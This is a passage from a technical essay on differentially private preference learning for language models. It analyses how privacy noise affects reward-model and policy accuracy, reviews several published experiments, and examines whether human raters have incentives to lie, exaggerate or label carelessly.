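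Noise mainly restrains raters who can tell when a contest is close. For a rater who can't tell, collecting more comparisons reduces the gain from lying, while moderate noise barely changes it. A company can make close contests harder to spot by keeping vote totals secret, but raters may still find them by asking the current model the same question several times and seeing how often its answer changes.

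## How much accuracy the noise costs

The noise that hides one rater's labels also obscures what the raters have in common. The loss of accuracy depends mainly on whether the company adds noise to every label or only once to a total.

Suppose 100,000 raters each choose between responses A and B, and a company uses their labels to estimate the share of the public that prefers B. If opinion is evenly split, the sampling error is about 0.16 percentage points. De-biased randomised response at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ turns each label into a value near 10 or −10, which raises the error to about 3.2 points. If raters trust the company with their true labels, it can instead count them and add Laplace noise to the total. At the same $\varepsilon$, that noise is typically about 14 votes, or 0.014 points.

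The noise in the count doesn't grow with the number of raters, so its effect on the share shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Randomised response adds separate noise to each of the $n$ labels. These errors partly cancel, but their total still grows with $\sqrt n$, so the error in the share shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

Collecting more labels can make up for the noise from randomised response, but the company needs $c(\varepsilon)^2$ times as many, where $c(\varepsilon)$ is the correction factor from the de-biased loss. That is about 5 times as many at $\varepsilon = 1$, 17 times at 0.5 and 400 times at 0.1. The multiple is larger when raters agree. If 95% of them prefer B, their labels vary little before randomisation, but afterwards they vary almost as much as if raters were evenly split, so at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the company needs about 2,100 times as many.

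### Error in the reward model

Chowdhury and colleagues proved similar results for a linear reward model with $d$ features. One of their measures is the typical error in the estimated reward gap between the two responses in a comparison. Without privacy it is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. Privacy adds

$$\frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} \;\;\text{(each label randomised)}, \qquad \frac{\mathrm{poly}(d)}{\varepsilon n} \;\;\text{(trusted company)},$$

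where $\mathrm{poly}(d)$ stands for some power of $d$. With ten features, 100,000 comparisons and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the error without privacy is 0.01, randomising each label adds 0.095, and a trusted company adds 0.0001 times a power of ten.

No method that randomises each label separately can improve on the first rate by more than a constant factor. When the company is trusted, the best power of $d$ is still unknown. Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the added error, measured by the distance between the estimated and true weights, is at least of order $\sqrt d/(\varepsilon n)$, but their method achieves $d^{3/2}/(\varepsilon n)$ at best. These rates differ by a factor of $d$, which is 1,000 with a thousand features.

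These rates also leave out constant factors, which we can put back for a simple case. Suppose every feature list has length 1, the features vary equally in all $d$ directions, the two responses in a comparison are independent, and raters are close to indifferent. Standard calculations then give a typical error in the reward gap of

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{No privacy}: &\quad 2\sqrt{d/n} \\
\text{Randomised response}: &\quad 2\,c(\varepsilon)\sqrt{d/n} \\
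\text{Noise added once, on its own}: &\quad 2\sqrt2\; d\,s/n .
\end{aligned}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise in objective perturbation, which is about 99 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. With ten features and 100,000 comparisons, the error without privacy is 0.020. The next table gives the total error, including sampling error.

| $\varepsilon$ per comparison | Randomised response | Noise added once |
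|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.034 |
| 0.002 | 20 | 1.4 |

If the true weights have length 1, a typical reward gap in this example is about 0.45. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, randomised response therefore produces an error almost as large as the gap, while adding noise once still leaves a usable reward model.

Neither method works at $\varepsilon = 0.002$, which gives a rater with 50 comparisons a rater-level $\varepsilon_r$ of 0.1. Reducing the error from privacy noise to 0.05 at that level would take about 2.8 million comparisons with a trusted company (56,000 raters with 50 each) and about 16 billion with randomised response.

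Strong preferences make the reward weights harder to estimate. If raters nearly always choose the same response, their labels are enough to tell that the reward gap is large, but not to estimate its size precisely. In the error bounds of Chowdhury and colleagues, this appears as a factor of $2 + e^{2W} + e^{-2W}$ when $L = 1$, where $L$ is the maximum length of a feature list and $W$ the maximum length of the weights. The factor is 9.5 for $W = 1$ and 405 for $W = 3$. It also multiplies the error without privacy. They suggest looking for bounds that depend less on $W$.

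The loss of accuracy also depends on which data are private. Chowdhury and colleagues compare their lower bound for label privacy with an earlier one for methods that protect whole records in a related problem. The privacy term in the squared error grows with $d$ when only labels are private and with $d^2$ when the features are private too. A company that protects the text of its users' prompts may therefore lose much more accuracy than one that protects only hired raters' labels.

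They also simulated 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons with $\varepsilon$ between 0.1 and 1, repeating each setting 100 times. The non-private estimate had the smallest error, followed by the trusted company's estimate and then the one from randomised labels.

### From reward error to policy quality

Raters and companies care about the policy, and a small error in the reward lowers the policy's value only slightly. Suppose the best policy would choose two responses equally often, but the reward model misjudges the gap between them by $h$. The policy then favors the wrong response, and its value, including the KL penalty, falls by about $\beta h^2/8$. With $\beta = 1$, an error of 0.2 lowers the value by about 0.005, and halving the error to 0.1 cuts the loss to a quarter of that, about 0.00125.

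Cho and Sun proved a general bound of this kind for a policy that a company derives from a private linear reward model. Their privacy unit is one full comparison record, and they assume that all raters share the same true reward. The policy's value falls short of the best possible by at most

$$\frac{\beta d}{n} + \frac{\beta d}{n^2\varepsilon^2},$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The first term is the loss without privacy, and the second is the loss from the noise. They are equal at $n = 1/\varepsilon^2$, so with more comparisons than that, privacy adds little to the loss. The crossover is at 100 comparisons for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 250,000 for $\varepsilon = 0.002$.

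If each of $k$ raters contributes $m$ comparisons, giving each rater a privacy level of $\varepsilon_r$ through group privacy requires $\varepsilon = \varepsilon_r/m$ per comparison. The privacy term becomes $\beta d/(k^2\varepsilon_r^2)$, so at a fixed $\varepsilon_r$, more comparisons from the same raters reduce the ordinary error but not the error from privacy noise. The crossover is at $k = m/\varepsilon_r^2$, which is 5,000 raters when each contributes 50 comparisons and $\varepsilon_r = 0.1$.

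### Why no private method can avoid the loss

Cho and Sun also proved that some loss is unavoidable. They assume that $\beta$ is fixed, $\varepsilon \le 1$, $\delta \le \varepsilon$, and $n$ is at least some multiple of $d$. Every private method then has a worst-case loss of at least order $d/n$, the same lower bound as without privacy. Privacy adds a second lower bound, of order $d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ or $1/(n\varepsilon)$, whichever is smaller.

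The proof uses an example with $d$ equally common prompts and two possible responses. On all but one prompt, the responses are equally good. On the remaining prompt, one is better by $h$, and the learner has to find out which.

Suppose $d = 10$, $n = 100{,}000$ and $h = 0.1$. About 10,000 comparisons then concern the important prompt, and raters pick the better response 52.5% of the time. Without privacy, the learner can count the labels and will almost certainly get the right answer.

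But if the other response were the better one, only about 500 of those honest labels would be different on average. By the same group privacy rule that limits what lying raters can achieve together, changing 500 labels at $\varepsilon = 0.002$ can raise any probability by a factor of at most $e^{500 \times 0.002} = e$. By the tight bound on total variation, the learner's chance of choosing a particular response can then differ by at most 0.46 between the two cases. Averaged over both cases, the learner must choose wrongly at least 27% of the time.

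The learner generally can't reliably tell the two cases apart if they differ in fewer than about $1/\varepsilon$ labels. On average they differ in about $nh/(2d)$ labels, so the learner can fail to identify the better response even when the reward gap $h$ is as large as about $2d/(n\varepsilon)$. The loss from a wrong choice is about $\beta h^2/8$ on one prompt in $d$, which gives an overall loss of order $d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$. For large $h$, the loss from a wrong choice grows only in proportion to $h$, which gives the $1/(n\varepsilon)$ in the second limit.

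The upper and lower bounds are both of order $d/n$ when $n$ is above $1/\varepsilon^2$. They also have the same order when $n$ is between $d/\varepsilon$ and $1/\varepsilon^2$, where privacy noise causes most of the loss. This second range exists only if $d$ is smaller than $1/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.002$ and ten features, it runs from 5,000 to 250,000 comparisons. It doesn't exist with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and more than two features.

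### What the constants hide

The upper bound treats several quantities as constants even though they can change with $d$ or $\beta$. One is $\lambda$, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $vv^\top$, where $v$ is the difference between two responses' feature lists. It measures how much the comparisons vary in the direction they cover least. With $\lambda$ written out, following the proof by Cho and Sun, the bound becomes

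$$\frac{\beta d}{\lambda n} + \frac{\beta d}{\lambda^2 n^2\varepsilon^2} .$$

The eigenvalues add up to the average squared length of $v$, which is at most $2L^2$ for independently drawn responses, so the smallest of the $d$ eigenvalues is at most $2L^2/d$. With $L = 1$, the two terms are at least of order $\beta d^2/n$ and $\beta d^3/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$, and the crossover is at least $d/(2\varepsilon^2)$. Cho and Sun's conclusion that privacy doesn't worsen the dependence on $d$ holds only if $\lambda$ stays fixed as $d$ grows, which is impossible when the features have bounded length.

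This also weakens the claim that the upper and lower bounds match. In the lower-bound example, only one feature varies, so $\lambda$ is zero and the upper bound doesn't apply. Even if the lower bound held for data that cover every direction, the privacy terms would differ by a factor of about $d^2$, which is the square of the gap that Chowdhury and colleagues left open.

Another constant measures how many times more often a trained policy can produce a response than the reference policy does. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, it can be as large as $e^{2\beta}$, which is 7.4 for $\beta = 1$ and about 485 million for $\beta = 10$. The bound therefore doesn't show that the loss grows only in proportion to $\beta$.

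In the simple case with noise added once, a more realistic crossover is $n = 2ds^2$, where the privacy noise equals the sampling error. For ten features and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, this is about $2{,}000/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$ requires about 200,000 instead of 100. Noise that looks negligible in the formula can therefore be the main source of error in a dataset of ordinary size.

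### Simulated preferences

Cho and Sun tested their approach on simulated preferences with seven features, a known true reward and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. They compared it with private DPO, which adds the noise while training the policy directly, and two-stage private RLHF, which splits the comparisons between reward training and policy training. The results below are averages over 30 runs with 1,000 comparisons, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$.

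| Method | Loss compared with the best policy | Loss as a share of the possible improvement | Runs that ended below the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model only | 0.024 | 0.43 | 6.7% |
| Two-stage private RLHF | 0.059 | 1.06 | 46.7% |
| Private DPO | 0.270 | 4.80 | 100% |

A share above 1 means training made the policy worse on average. With only 100 comparisons, even the private reward model led to a worse policy in 86.7% of runs.

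The private reward model's large advantage over private DPO depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$, the KL penalty is strong, so random changes to the policy are penalized heavily. At $\beta = 1$, both methods had a loss of about 0.043 with 1,000 comparisons. At $\beta = 2$, private DPO had a lower loss than the private reward model with 100 comparisons (0.176 against 0.323) but a higher loss with 1,000 (0.093 against 0.070). A larger $\beta$ makes the policy more aggressive, which magnifies errors in the reward model, so the private reward model needs more data to outperform private DPO.

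These results also allow a rough check on the crossover. At $\beta = 1$ and 1,000 comparisons, the private reward model's loss fell from about 0.043 at $\varepsilon = 1$ to 0.020 at $\varepsilon = 2$. If the loss has the form $a + b/\varepsilon^2$, then $a$ is about 0.012 and $b$ about 0.031, so privacy noise would account for roughly 70% of the loss at $\varepsilon = 1$. Yet according to the formula without its constants, 1,000 comparisons should be a thousand times more than enough to make the noise negligible. Extrapolating with the theoretical rates puts the crossover near 2,500 comparisons, close to the estimate of $2{,}000/\varepsilon^2$. Two averages can't determine the missing constant precisely, but they suggest that it is in the thousands.

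### A private reward model for real conversations

To test on real preferences, Cho and Sun used HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people compared AI responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained on 32,000 comparisons and tested on 8,000. They kept the language model Gemma-2B-IT fixed and trained only a linear reward head with 2,049 parameters. The privacy unit was one comparison record. They averaged the results over three runs.

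The private reward model gave the preferred response the higher score in 58.9% of test comparisons at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, 59.4% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 59.7% at $\varepsilon = 2$. Guessing would give 50%. Private DPO scored about 52% and two-stage private RLHF about 53% at all three levels.

Cho and Sun scored the methods differently, which makes that comparison less informative. For their own method, they checked which response had the higher reward. For the other two, they checked which response the trained policy was more likely to produce, measured by total log-probability. A longer response usually has a lower total, so this score depends partly on length, as well as on which responses the language model was already likely to produce before training. Two-stage RLHF scored slightly lower at $\varepsilon = 2$ than at 0.5, which suggests that the score had little to do with how much the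 policy learned. The methods also trained different numbers of parameters (102,400 in the policies).

Neither the main results nor the appendix includes a reward model trained without noise, so the experiment doesn't measure the accuracy lost to privacy. Raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.5 to 2 improved accuracy by less than one percentage point, about as much as the results varied between runs. Cho and Sun attribute this to the fixed features, since a linear head can only use what Gemma already represents. If they are right, privacy noise caused little of the remaining error in this range, but the results can't show what would happen at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

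Their theorem doesn't settle the matter either, because it requires $n$ to be at least $(32L^2/\lambda)\log(d/\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the probability that the bound fails. With the largest possible $\lambda$, Gemma's 2,048 features and a $\rho$ of 5%, the minimum is about 350,000 comparisons, more than ten times as many as they used.

### Private labels in direct preference optimization

Jiang and colleagues compared private and non-private training on the full HH-RLHF dataset, which has about 161,000 comparisons. They trained language models with PrivDPO, their version of direct preference optimization that randomises one coefficient for each comparison. The privacy unit was a single label. The table gives reward accuracy, which is how often training raised the preferred response's log-probability by more than the other response's. This measure corrects for how likely each response was before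 training.

| | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivDPO, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 56.9% | 59.4% | 61.1% |
| PrivDPO, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 59.8% | 63.6% | 64.9% |
| No privacy | 62.5% | 64.8% | 66.2% |

At $\varepsilon = 1$, Qwen and Llama lost little more than one percentage point of accuracy, close to the variation that Jiang and colleagues saw between runs. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, they lost about five points. Qwen lost 8% of its accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing at $\varepsilon = 1$, and 36% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The loss was larger on the measure that Jiang and colleagues consider most important, the average margin by which training favoured the preferred response. Qwen's margin was 20% smaller than without privacy at $\varepsilon = 1$, and 61% smaller at $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

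The noise also made the models' writing worse. GPT-4.1 compared responses from private models trained at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ with responses from non-private ones, and preferred the private model's response 40% of the time for Pythia, 49% for Qwen and 43% for Llama. The private models had still clearly learned from preference training, since they beat the models from before that training 61%, 75% and 73% of the time.

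To see why a label-level $\varepsilon$ of 1 costs so little accuracy here, we can use the factor $c(\varepsilon)^2$ again. PrivDPO's random coefficients are about as noisy as de-biased labels, so 161,000 private labels contain roughly as much information as the following number of ordinary ones:

| $\varepsilon$ per label | Equivalent number of ordinary labels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34,000 |
| 0.5 | 9,700 |
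| 0.1 | 400 |
| 0.002 | 0.2 |

The small loss of accuracy at $\varepsilon = 1$ therefore suggests that about 34,000 labels are nearly enough for these models to learn most of what they learn from this dataset. The loss could be larger under stricter privacy. Jiang and colleagues tested values of $\varepsilon$ between 0.5 and 2, and the equivalent number of labels is 24 times smaller at 0.1 than at 0.5.

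Their results also include ordinary randomised response, which does not correct for the random flips. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it gave Qwen an accuracy of 58.6%, only slightly below PrivDPO's 59.4%. The uncorrected model learned which responses people preferred but favoured them much more weakly, with an average margin of 0.040, compared with 0.154 for PrivDPO and 0.393 without privacy. The ratio of the first two margins, about 0.26, is close to what theory predicts at the start of training, because random flips multiply the average gradient from each label by $1/c(0.5) = 0.245$.

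Accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ rose to 63.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and to about 65% for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Larger models may be less affected by noise, or they may simply learn preferences better. The results across sizes don't distinguish these explanations because they compare PrivDPO with randomised response, not with non-private training.

### The number of trained parameters

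Jiang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B with DP-SGD, which protects the whole comparison record and adds noise to every parameter. Even at $\varepsilon = 16$, accuracy was 55%, compared with 64% without privacy. The average margin fell from 0.39 to 0.01, so the model learned almost nothing about the strength of people's preferences. Changing the clipping threshold didn't clearly help.

By contrast, Cho and Sun achieved 58.9% on the same kind of data at an $\varepsilon$ of only 0.5, also with record privacy and DP-SGD. Much of the difference probably comes from the number of trained parameters. DP-SGD adds independent noise for each parameter, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of their number, while clipping limits the length of each gradient. With three billion parameters instead of 2,049, the noise is about 1,200 times as long relative to the largest allowed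 gradient.

A small reward head avoids most of this noise, but it can't learn anything that the fixed features don't represent. PrivDPO avoids it by protecting only the label. So the accuracy lost at a given $\varepsilon$ depends heavily on what the company trains and what it protects.

### When noise improves the result

With best-of-$N$ sampling, some noise can even help. The highest-scoring of many responses tends to be one that the reward model overrates. Jain and colleagues showed that adding random noise to the scores reduces this problem and also protects the reward model's training data. Their privacy unit is one person's data, and the guarantee covers one response.

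Let $e$ be the typical error of the reward model and let $C$ measure how far the desired policy departs from the reference model, with $C = 1$ for no departure. Up to constants, and with enough sampled responses, noise of scale $g$ gives an expected loss of

$$gC + \frac{e^2}{g} + e\sqrt{C} .$$

More noise makes the selection more random, which increases the first term, but it also reduces the harm from the reward model's mistakes. The best scale is $g = e/\sqrt C$. Privacy requires a scale of at least $2\Delta_r/\varepsilon$, where $\Delta_r$ is the most that one person's data can change any reward. The required noise is therefore no more than the best amount if

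$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \frac{2\Delta_r\sqrt{C}}{e}.$$

With $\Delta_r = 0.1$, $C = 2$ and $e = 0.35$, the threshold is about 0.8. Jain and colleagues call privacy above this threshold free, because no selection method can guarantee a lower-order loss with a reward model this inaccurate.

But the threshold depends on how accurate the reward model is. If its typical error falls from 0.35 to 0.05, the threshold rises from 0.8 to 5.7, because an accurate model needs less random selection. More training data can lower the threshold by reducing each person's effect on the rewards. With $\Delta_r = 0.001$ and the original error of 0.35, the threshold is only 0.008. Privacy would then reduce accuracy very little because no individual has much influence, which is a better reason than having an inaccurate reward model. A company can't easily check which case applies, because it doesn't know $C$.

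Jain and colleagues also developed a method that doesn't need to know the threshold. It adds noise to the rewards and to a cut-off, and rejects responses that score below the cut-off. They tested it on the language model Phi-3-Mini with 4,096 sampled responses per prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the private method raised accuracy by 7.5% with one reward model, compared with 7.6% for the same method without noise. With a weaker reward model, ordinary best-of-$N$ sampling lowered accuracy by 5.2%, while the private method raised it by 0.8%.

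Results on MMLU, a set of exam questions, were less clear. With two of the reward models, the private method raised accuracy by 2.8% and 5.6%, compared with 4.7% and 8.2% without noise. The standard errors were between 2.3 and 3.7 points, so the differences between the private and noiseless results could be due to chance.

We can infer little from these small losses about how much accuracy is lost at a particular $\varepsilon$. The experiments compare methods at fixed noise levels, and converting a noise level into $\varepsilon$ requires $\Delta_r$, which is hard to establish for a deep reward model. At the same noise level, the guarantee is ten times weaker if one person can move a reward by 0.1 instead of 0.01. The tests also measure correct answers to exam and mathematics questions, not how well the selected responses match people's preferences.

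### Accuracy when the unit is a rater

Protecting everything a rater contributes is much harder. In the summarisation experiment by Zhang, Lei and colleagues, every private method did worse than no preference training at all, even with an $\varepsilon_r$ of 3. For raters with 50 labels each, that $\varepsilon_r$ allows 0.06 per label. At that level, 161,000 randomised labels are about as useful as 145 ordinary ones.

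Their own method, AUP-RLHF, avoids that loss because it doesn't randomise labels one by one. But it still has to hide one rater among the experiment's 1,800, while a method that protects single comparisons in the same dataset has to hide only one comparison among 90,000. Recruiting more raters, each with fewer comparisons, would give the same rater-level guarantee with less loss of accuracy.

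## When lying and honesty both gain little

The accuracy results all assume that raters label honestly, but under the incentive theorem raters have very little reason to lie and just as little reason to tell the truth. Nissim and colleagues raised three objections to relying on the theorem. First, it doesn't fix a value for $\varepsilon$, and a smaller value weakens the motive to lie but also makes the outcome less accurate. Second, every report is approximately dominant, even a random one, because no single report changes the outcome much. Third, a particular lie is sometimes exactly dominant, meaning it does at least as well as honesty whatever the others report.

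A dominant lie is dangerous because every rater may tell it. One false report hardly affects the outcome of a differentially private method, but hundreds of identical ones can decide it.

### How tiny gains add up

In Nissim and colleagues' pricing example, a seller of a digital good can charge either 0.5 or 1. Some buyers value it at a little more than 0.5 and others at a little more than 1. The exponential mechanism picks the price based on the buyers' reported values, with revenue as the score, and each buyer then decides whether to buy. Every buyer prefers the lower price, and each low report makes it more likely, so all buyers should claim the lower value. If they all really have the higher value, the price will almost certainly be 0.5, and the seller will earn half of what honest reports would have brought in.

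A buyer gains very little by understating their value. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the gain is at most 0.006, and it is that large only if the two prices were about equally likely. If 999 other buyers honestly report the higher value, the gain is less than a trillionth.

The same thing can happen in reward learning. Suppose 1,000 raters each report a value between 0 and 1 for two policies, A and B, and the exponential mechanism with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ picks one based on the totals.

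| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| True value to each of 600 raters | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| True value to each of 400 raters | 0 | 1 |
| Total if everyone is honest | 330 | 670 |
| Total if everyone exaggerates to 0 or 1 | 600 | 400 |

With honest reports, B wins almost surely and the average rater gets 0.67. But each of the 600 raters slightly prefers A, and can help A win by reporting 1 for A and 0 for B. If they all do this, A wins almost surely and the average rater gets 0.33.

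A single rater gains little by exaggerating. One exaggeration raises the log-odds of A by 0.045, which raises the probability of A by at most $\tanh(0.045/4)$, or about 0.011. The rater values A only 0.1 more than B, so the gain is at most 0.0011. Exaggerating is still an exactly dominant strategy, because it never makes A less likely. The 600 raters don't need to coordinate, and A becomes the likelier winner once 378 of them exaggerate. Average welfare falls by half even though the incentive theorem holds for each rater.

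Ordinary labels produce the same reversal. Suppose each rater labels one comparison between A and B, and the values in the table are their rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an honest rater in the larger group picks A 52.5% of the time, while one in the smaller group picks B 73% of the time, so B gets 577 of the 1,000 labels on average. If everyone always picks their favourite, A gets 600. Exaggeration turns the method into a majority vote, which ignores how much more the smaller group cares (ten times as much).

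Private selection can create a motive to lie where a simpler rule would not. In *Is Privacy Compatible with Truthfulness?*, Xiao (2012) studied how to choose a point on a line when each person wants it close to their own location. Choosing the median location, a rule that Kleine Buening and colleagues apply to reward weights, is exactly truthful. Xiao proved that the exponential mechanism is not truthful for this problem at any $\varepsilon$.

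Suppose the point is the length of a model's answers, from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest. Rater 1 wants 0 and Rater 2 wants 2/3. If Rater 2 claims to want 1, every length has the same total distance from the two reported ideals, so the mechanism picks a length uniformly at random. That length is on average 0.278 away from what Rater 2 wants.

If Rater 2 is honest, lengths above 2/3 become less likely, because both raters find them too long. But they are at most 1/3 away from Rater 2's ideal, while the shortest lengths are up to 2/3 away. At $\varepsilon = 2$, honesty therefore increases Rater 2's average distance from the ideal to 0.284. Lying reduces it by only 0.006, but under the median rule the lie would have gained nothing.

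### Why raters might be honest anyway

Xiao reports McSherry and Talwar's argument that people with so little to gain from lying might as well be honest. Lying usually has some cost, such as the effort of working out a strategy, the risk of losing the job, or simple discomfort. If every rater's cost exceeds the theorem's limit on what they can gain, honesty is strictly the best choice. For example, if the best policy is worth \$100 more to a rater than the worst, and the rater-level $\varepsilon_r$ is 0.1, a cost of just over \$5 is enough. Approximate truthfulness then becomes exact, provided the company is right about the cost.

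The argument works well against complicated lies. In the earlier Borda example, the lying rater had to know that a and b were close and that c and d had no chance. Finding that out takes work, and a mistake could backfire.

Differential privacy works less well against exaggeration. A rater can exaggerate without knowing anything about the other raters, simply by picking the response they like better every time. This takes less effort than imitating the random choices of the Bradley–Terry model. A preference for honesty may not help either, since few raters would see exaggerating this way as lying.

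### Raters who value privacy

A rater may also want to keep their preferences secret. Xiao models this by reducing the rater's utility according to how much information the outcome reveals about those preferences. A rater who submits the same report whatever their real preferences reveals nothing, so they lose no utility. An honest rater loses some utility even under differential privacy, because a positive $\varepsilon$ still allows a small leak.

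If the benefit of honesty is smaller than that cost, the rater prefers to lie. Xiao shows that this can happen with a method that is private and, when nobody values privacy, exactly truthful. The method counts how many people chose each location, adds noise to the counts, places the facility at the median, and publishes the noisy counts. In some cases, the benefit of reporting one's real location shrinks exponentially as the number of people grows, while the information cost of honesty stays above $\varepsilon$. With enough people, everyone in that position would rather report a fixed location.

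Xiao proved a similar result for any published summary that can accurately answer a rich set of questions about the data. For almost every dataset, such a summary must reveal a substantial amount about at least one person. A company that publishes artificial comparisons based on its raters' labels might therefore give some raters a reason to lie, even if the artificial comparisons are differentially private.

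Chen, Chong and colleagues (2011), in *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about simple votes. They assumed that an outcome does little harm to a person's privacy if it would have been about equally likely whatever the person reported. Under $\varepsilon$-privacy, the harm is then at most some amount $F$, which approaches zero as $\varepsilon$ does.

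Suppose the noise has already been drawn in a noisy majority vote between policies P and Q. If a rater's vote doesn't change the winner, the rater gets the same policy and the same privacy harm whether they lie or vote honestly. If it does change the winner, an honest vote gets the rater their preferred policy, and the two privacy harms differ by at most $2F$. So honesty is the best choice whenever the rater values the preferred policy at least $2F$ more than the other one. If the rater values it 0.1 more, this condition holds as long as $F$ is at most 0.05.

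The argument holds even if a vote almost never decides the result, because it compares the benefit and the cost only in cases where the vote matters. Chen and colleagues explain that a smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces the expected privacy cost faster than it reduces the rater's influence. A suitable $\varepsilon$ may therefore be fairly large if raters care much more about the policy than about privacy.

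Chen and colleagues assume that the privacy cost of an outcome does not depend on what the rater reported, whereas in Xiao's model a rater can avoid it by submitting a report unrelated to their preferences. Their result for votes also doesn't address exaggeration, since a single vote can't express the strength of a preference. Chen and colleagues add payments for problems where people report how much they value each outcome.

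### Little influence, little effort

Privacy also gives raters less reason to label carefully. In a private vote with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a rater who works out which policy is better and votes for it, instead of flipping a coin, raises that policy's chance of winning by at most 1.25 percentage points, and by that much only in a near tie. If the better policy is worth \$100 more to the rater, careful work is worth at most \$1.25, and usually far less. Nissim and colleagues point out that economists have used the same lack of influence to explain why members of large groups leave others to pay for public goods.

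A rater on a flat fee per comparison earns the same for a careless label as for a careful one. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes this as moral hazard, since raters don't bear the full consequences of poor work. It proposes contracts that tie pay to monitoring, which checks a rater's labels either against an expert's or for self-consistency. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) likewise models a rater who chooses how much effort to make after seeing how pay depends on the monitoring result. The contract must also offer at least as much as the rater could get by refusing it.

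Monitoring raters by expert labels or by self-consistency can discourage honest answers. An expert's labels are a good standard for raters who apply a company's guidelines, but a bonus for matching those labels penalises a rater who honestly disagrees. A bonus for self-consistency rewards exaggeration under the Bradley–Terry model. If an honest rater's rewards for two responses differ by 1, they pick the one they prefer 73% of the time, so they give the same answer on two viewings only 61% of the time ($0.73^2 + 0.27^2 = 0.61$). A rater who always picks their favourite, or always picks the response they like less, is consistent every time.

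Companies can't assume that careless labels will cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in two datasets systematically skewed the results. Removing the most inconsistent raters moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

For unpaid users, *Users as Annotators* suggests generating the two responses with different models, one known to be better than the other. A user who often prefers the weaker model's responses is probably not paying attention, and the company can give that user's labels less weight. This discourages random clicking only if users care how much their labels count, and it may also exclude people who honestly prefer the weaker model's style.

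### Binding people to their reports

Nissim and colleagues' own remedy is to penalize lies by occasionally making people act on them. With probability $1-q$, their method runs the exponential mechanism. With probability $q$, it picks an outcome at random, regardless of the reports, and then makes each person act as if their report were true.

In the pricing example, the method would sometimes pick the price by a coin toss. At a price of 1, it would not sell to anyone who had claimed to value the product at only a little more than 0.5, so a buyer who had lied would miss a worthwhile purchase.

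For this to deter every lie, each lie must be costly at some outcome. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest such cost across all possible lies, and let $\tilde p$ be the least likely of these outcomes' probabilities in the random draw. Binding then costs a liar at least $\tilde p\gamma$ on average. A lie gains less than $2\varepsilon$ under the exponential mechanism, so honesty is strictly the best choice if

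$$q\,\tilde p\,\gamma \;\ge\; 2\varepsilon .$$

The small random part of the method reduces average utility, and so does the noise in the exponential mechanism. When the goal is to maximise the average utility of $k$ people over a set $O$ of outcomes, Nissim and colleagues balance the two and prove that the total loss is at most

$$6\sqrt{\frac{1}{\tilde p\gamma k}\,\ln\frac{k\,\tilde p\gamma\,|O|}{2}},$$

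provided that $k$ is large enough. With 100 policies that are equally likely in the random draw, $\tilde p$ is 0.01. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, the formulas give these results:

| Raters | $\varepsilon$ | Probability $q$ of a random policy | Limit on the loss in average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 21% | 0.62 |
| 100 million | 0.000012 | 2.5% | 0.07 |

Utility runs from 0 to 1, so a limit of 0.62 gives very little information about how good the policy will be. With fewer than about 350,000 raters, the limit exceeds 1 and gives no information.

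Tighter calculations help considerably. Under the exponential mechanism a lie gains at most $\tanh(\varepsilon/4)$, which is less than $\varepsilon/4$, so $q$ can be $\varepsilon/(4\tilde p\gamma)$, or $250\,\varepsilon$ in this example. Huang and Kannan, in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*, also show that the mechanism maximises total expected utility plus $2/\varepsilon$ times the entropy of its choice. The entropy of a choice among 100 policies is at most $\ln 100$, so average utility falls short of the best by at most $2\ln(100)/(k\varepsilon)$. The combined loss is then at most

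$$250\,\varepsilon + \frac{2\ln 100}{k\,\varepsilon} .$$

With the best choice of $\varepsilon$, this is almost 1 for 10,000 raters, 0.30 for 100,000, 0.10 for a million, and 0.01 for 100 million. The difficulty is mostly that $\tilde p$ is small. A company could raise $\tilde p$ by limiting the random draw to a few policies, as long as those policies still leave a rater worse off for any lie.

Binding people to their reports is not enough without privacy. Nissim and colleagues give the example of $n$ buyers who each value a product at either $1/n$ or a little more than 1. The seller charges 1 if anyone reports the high value, and $1/n$ otherwise. If everyone reports the low value, each buyer pays only $1/n$. A high-value buyer who instead reports honestly raises the price to 1 and loses nearly all the benefit of buying. A small chance of punishment can't outweigh such a large gain from lying,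 so the method must first limit the gain.

### What binding could mean for a shared model

Each buyer makes a separate decision, which a seller can hold them to, but raters of a shared model all get the same policy even if their reports differ. To use this remedy, the company would have to give each rater something that depends on that rater's own labels.

Chen and colleagues describe a poll from later work by Nissim and two co-authors. People vote on which of two magazines is more popular, and each receives a copy of the one they chose. A company could similarly give each rater, with some small probability, a personal assistant trained only on that rater's labels. Someone who had pretended to hate politeness could then end up having to use a rude assistant.

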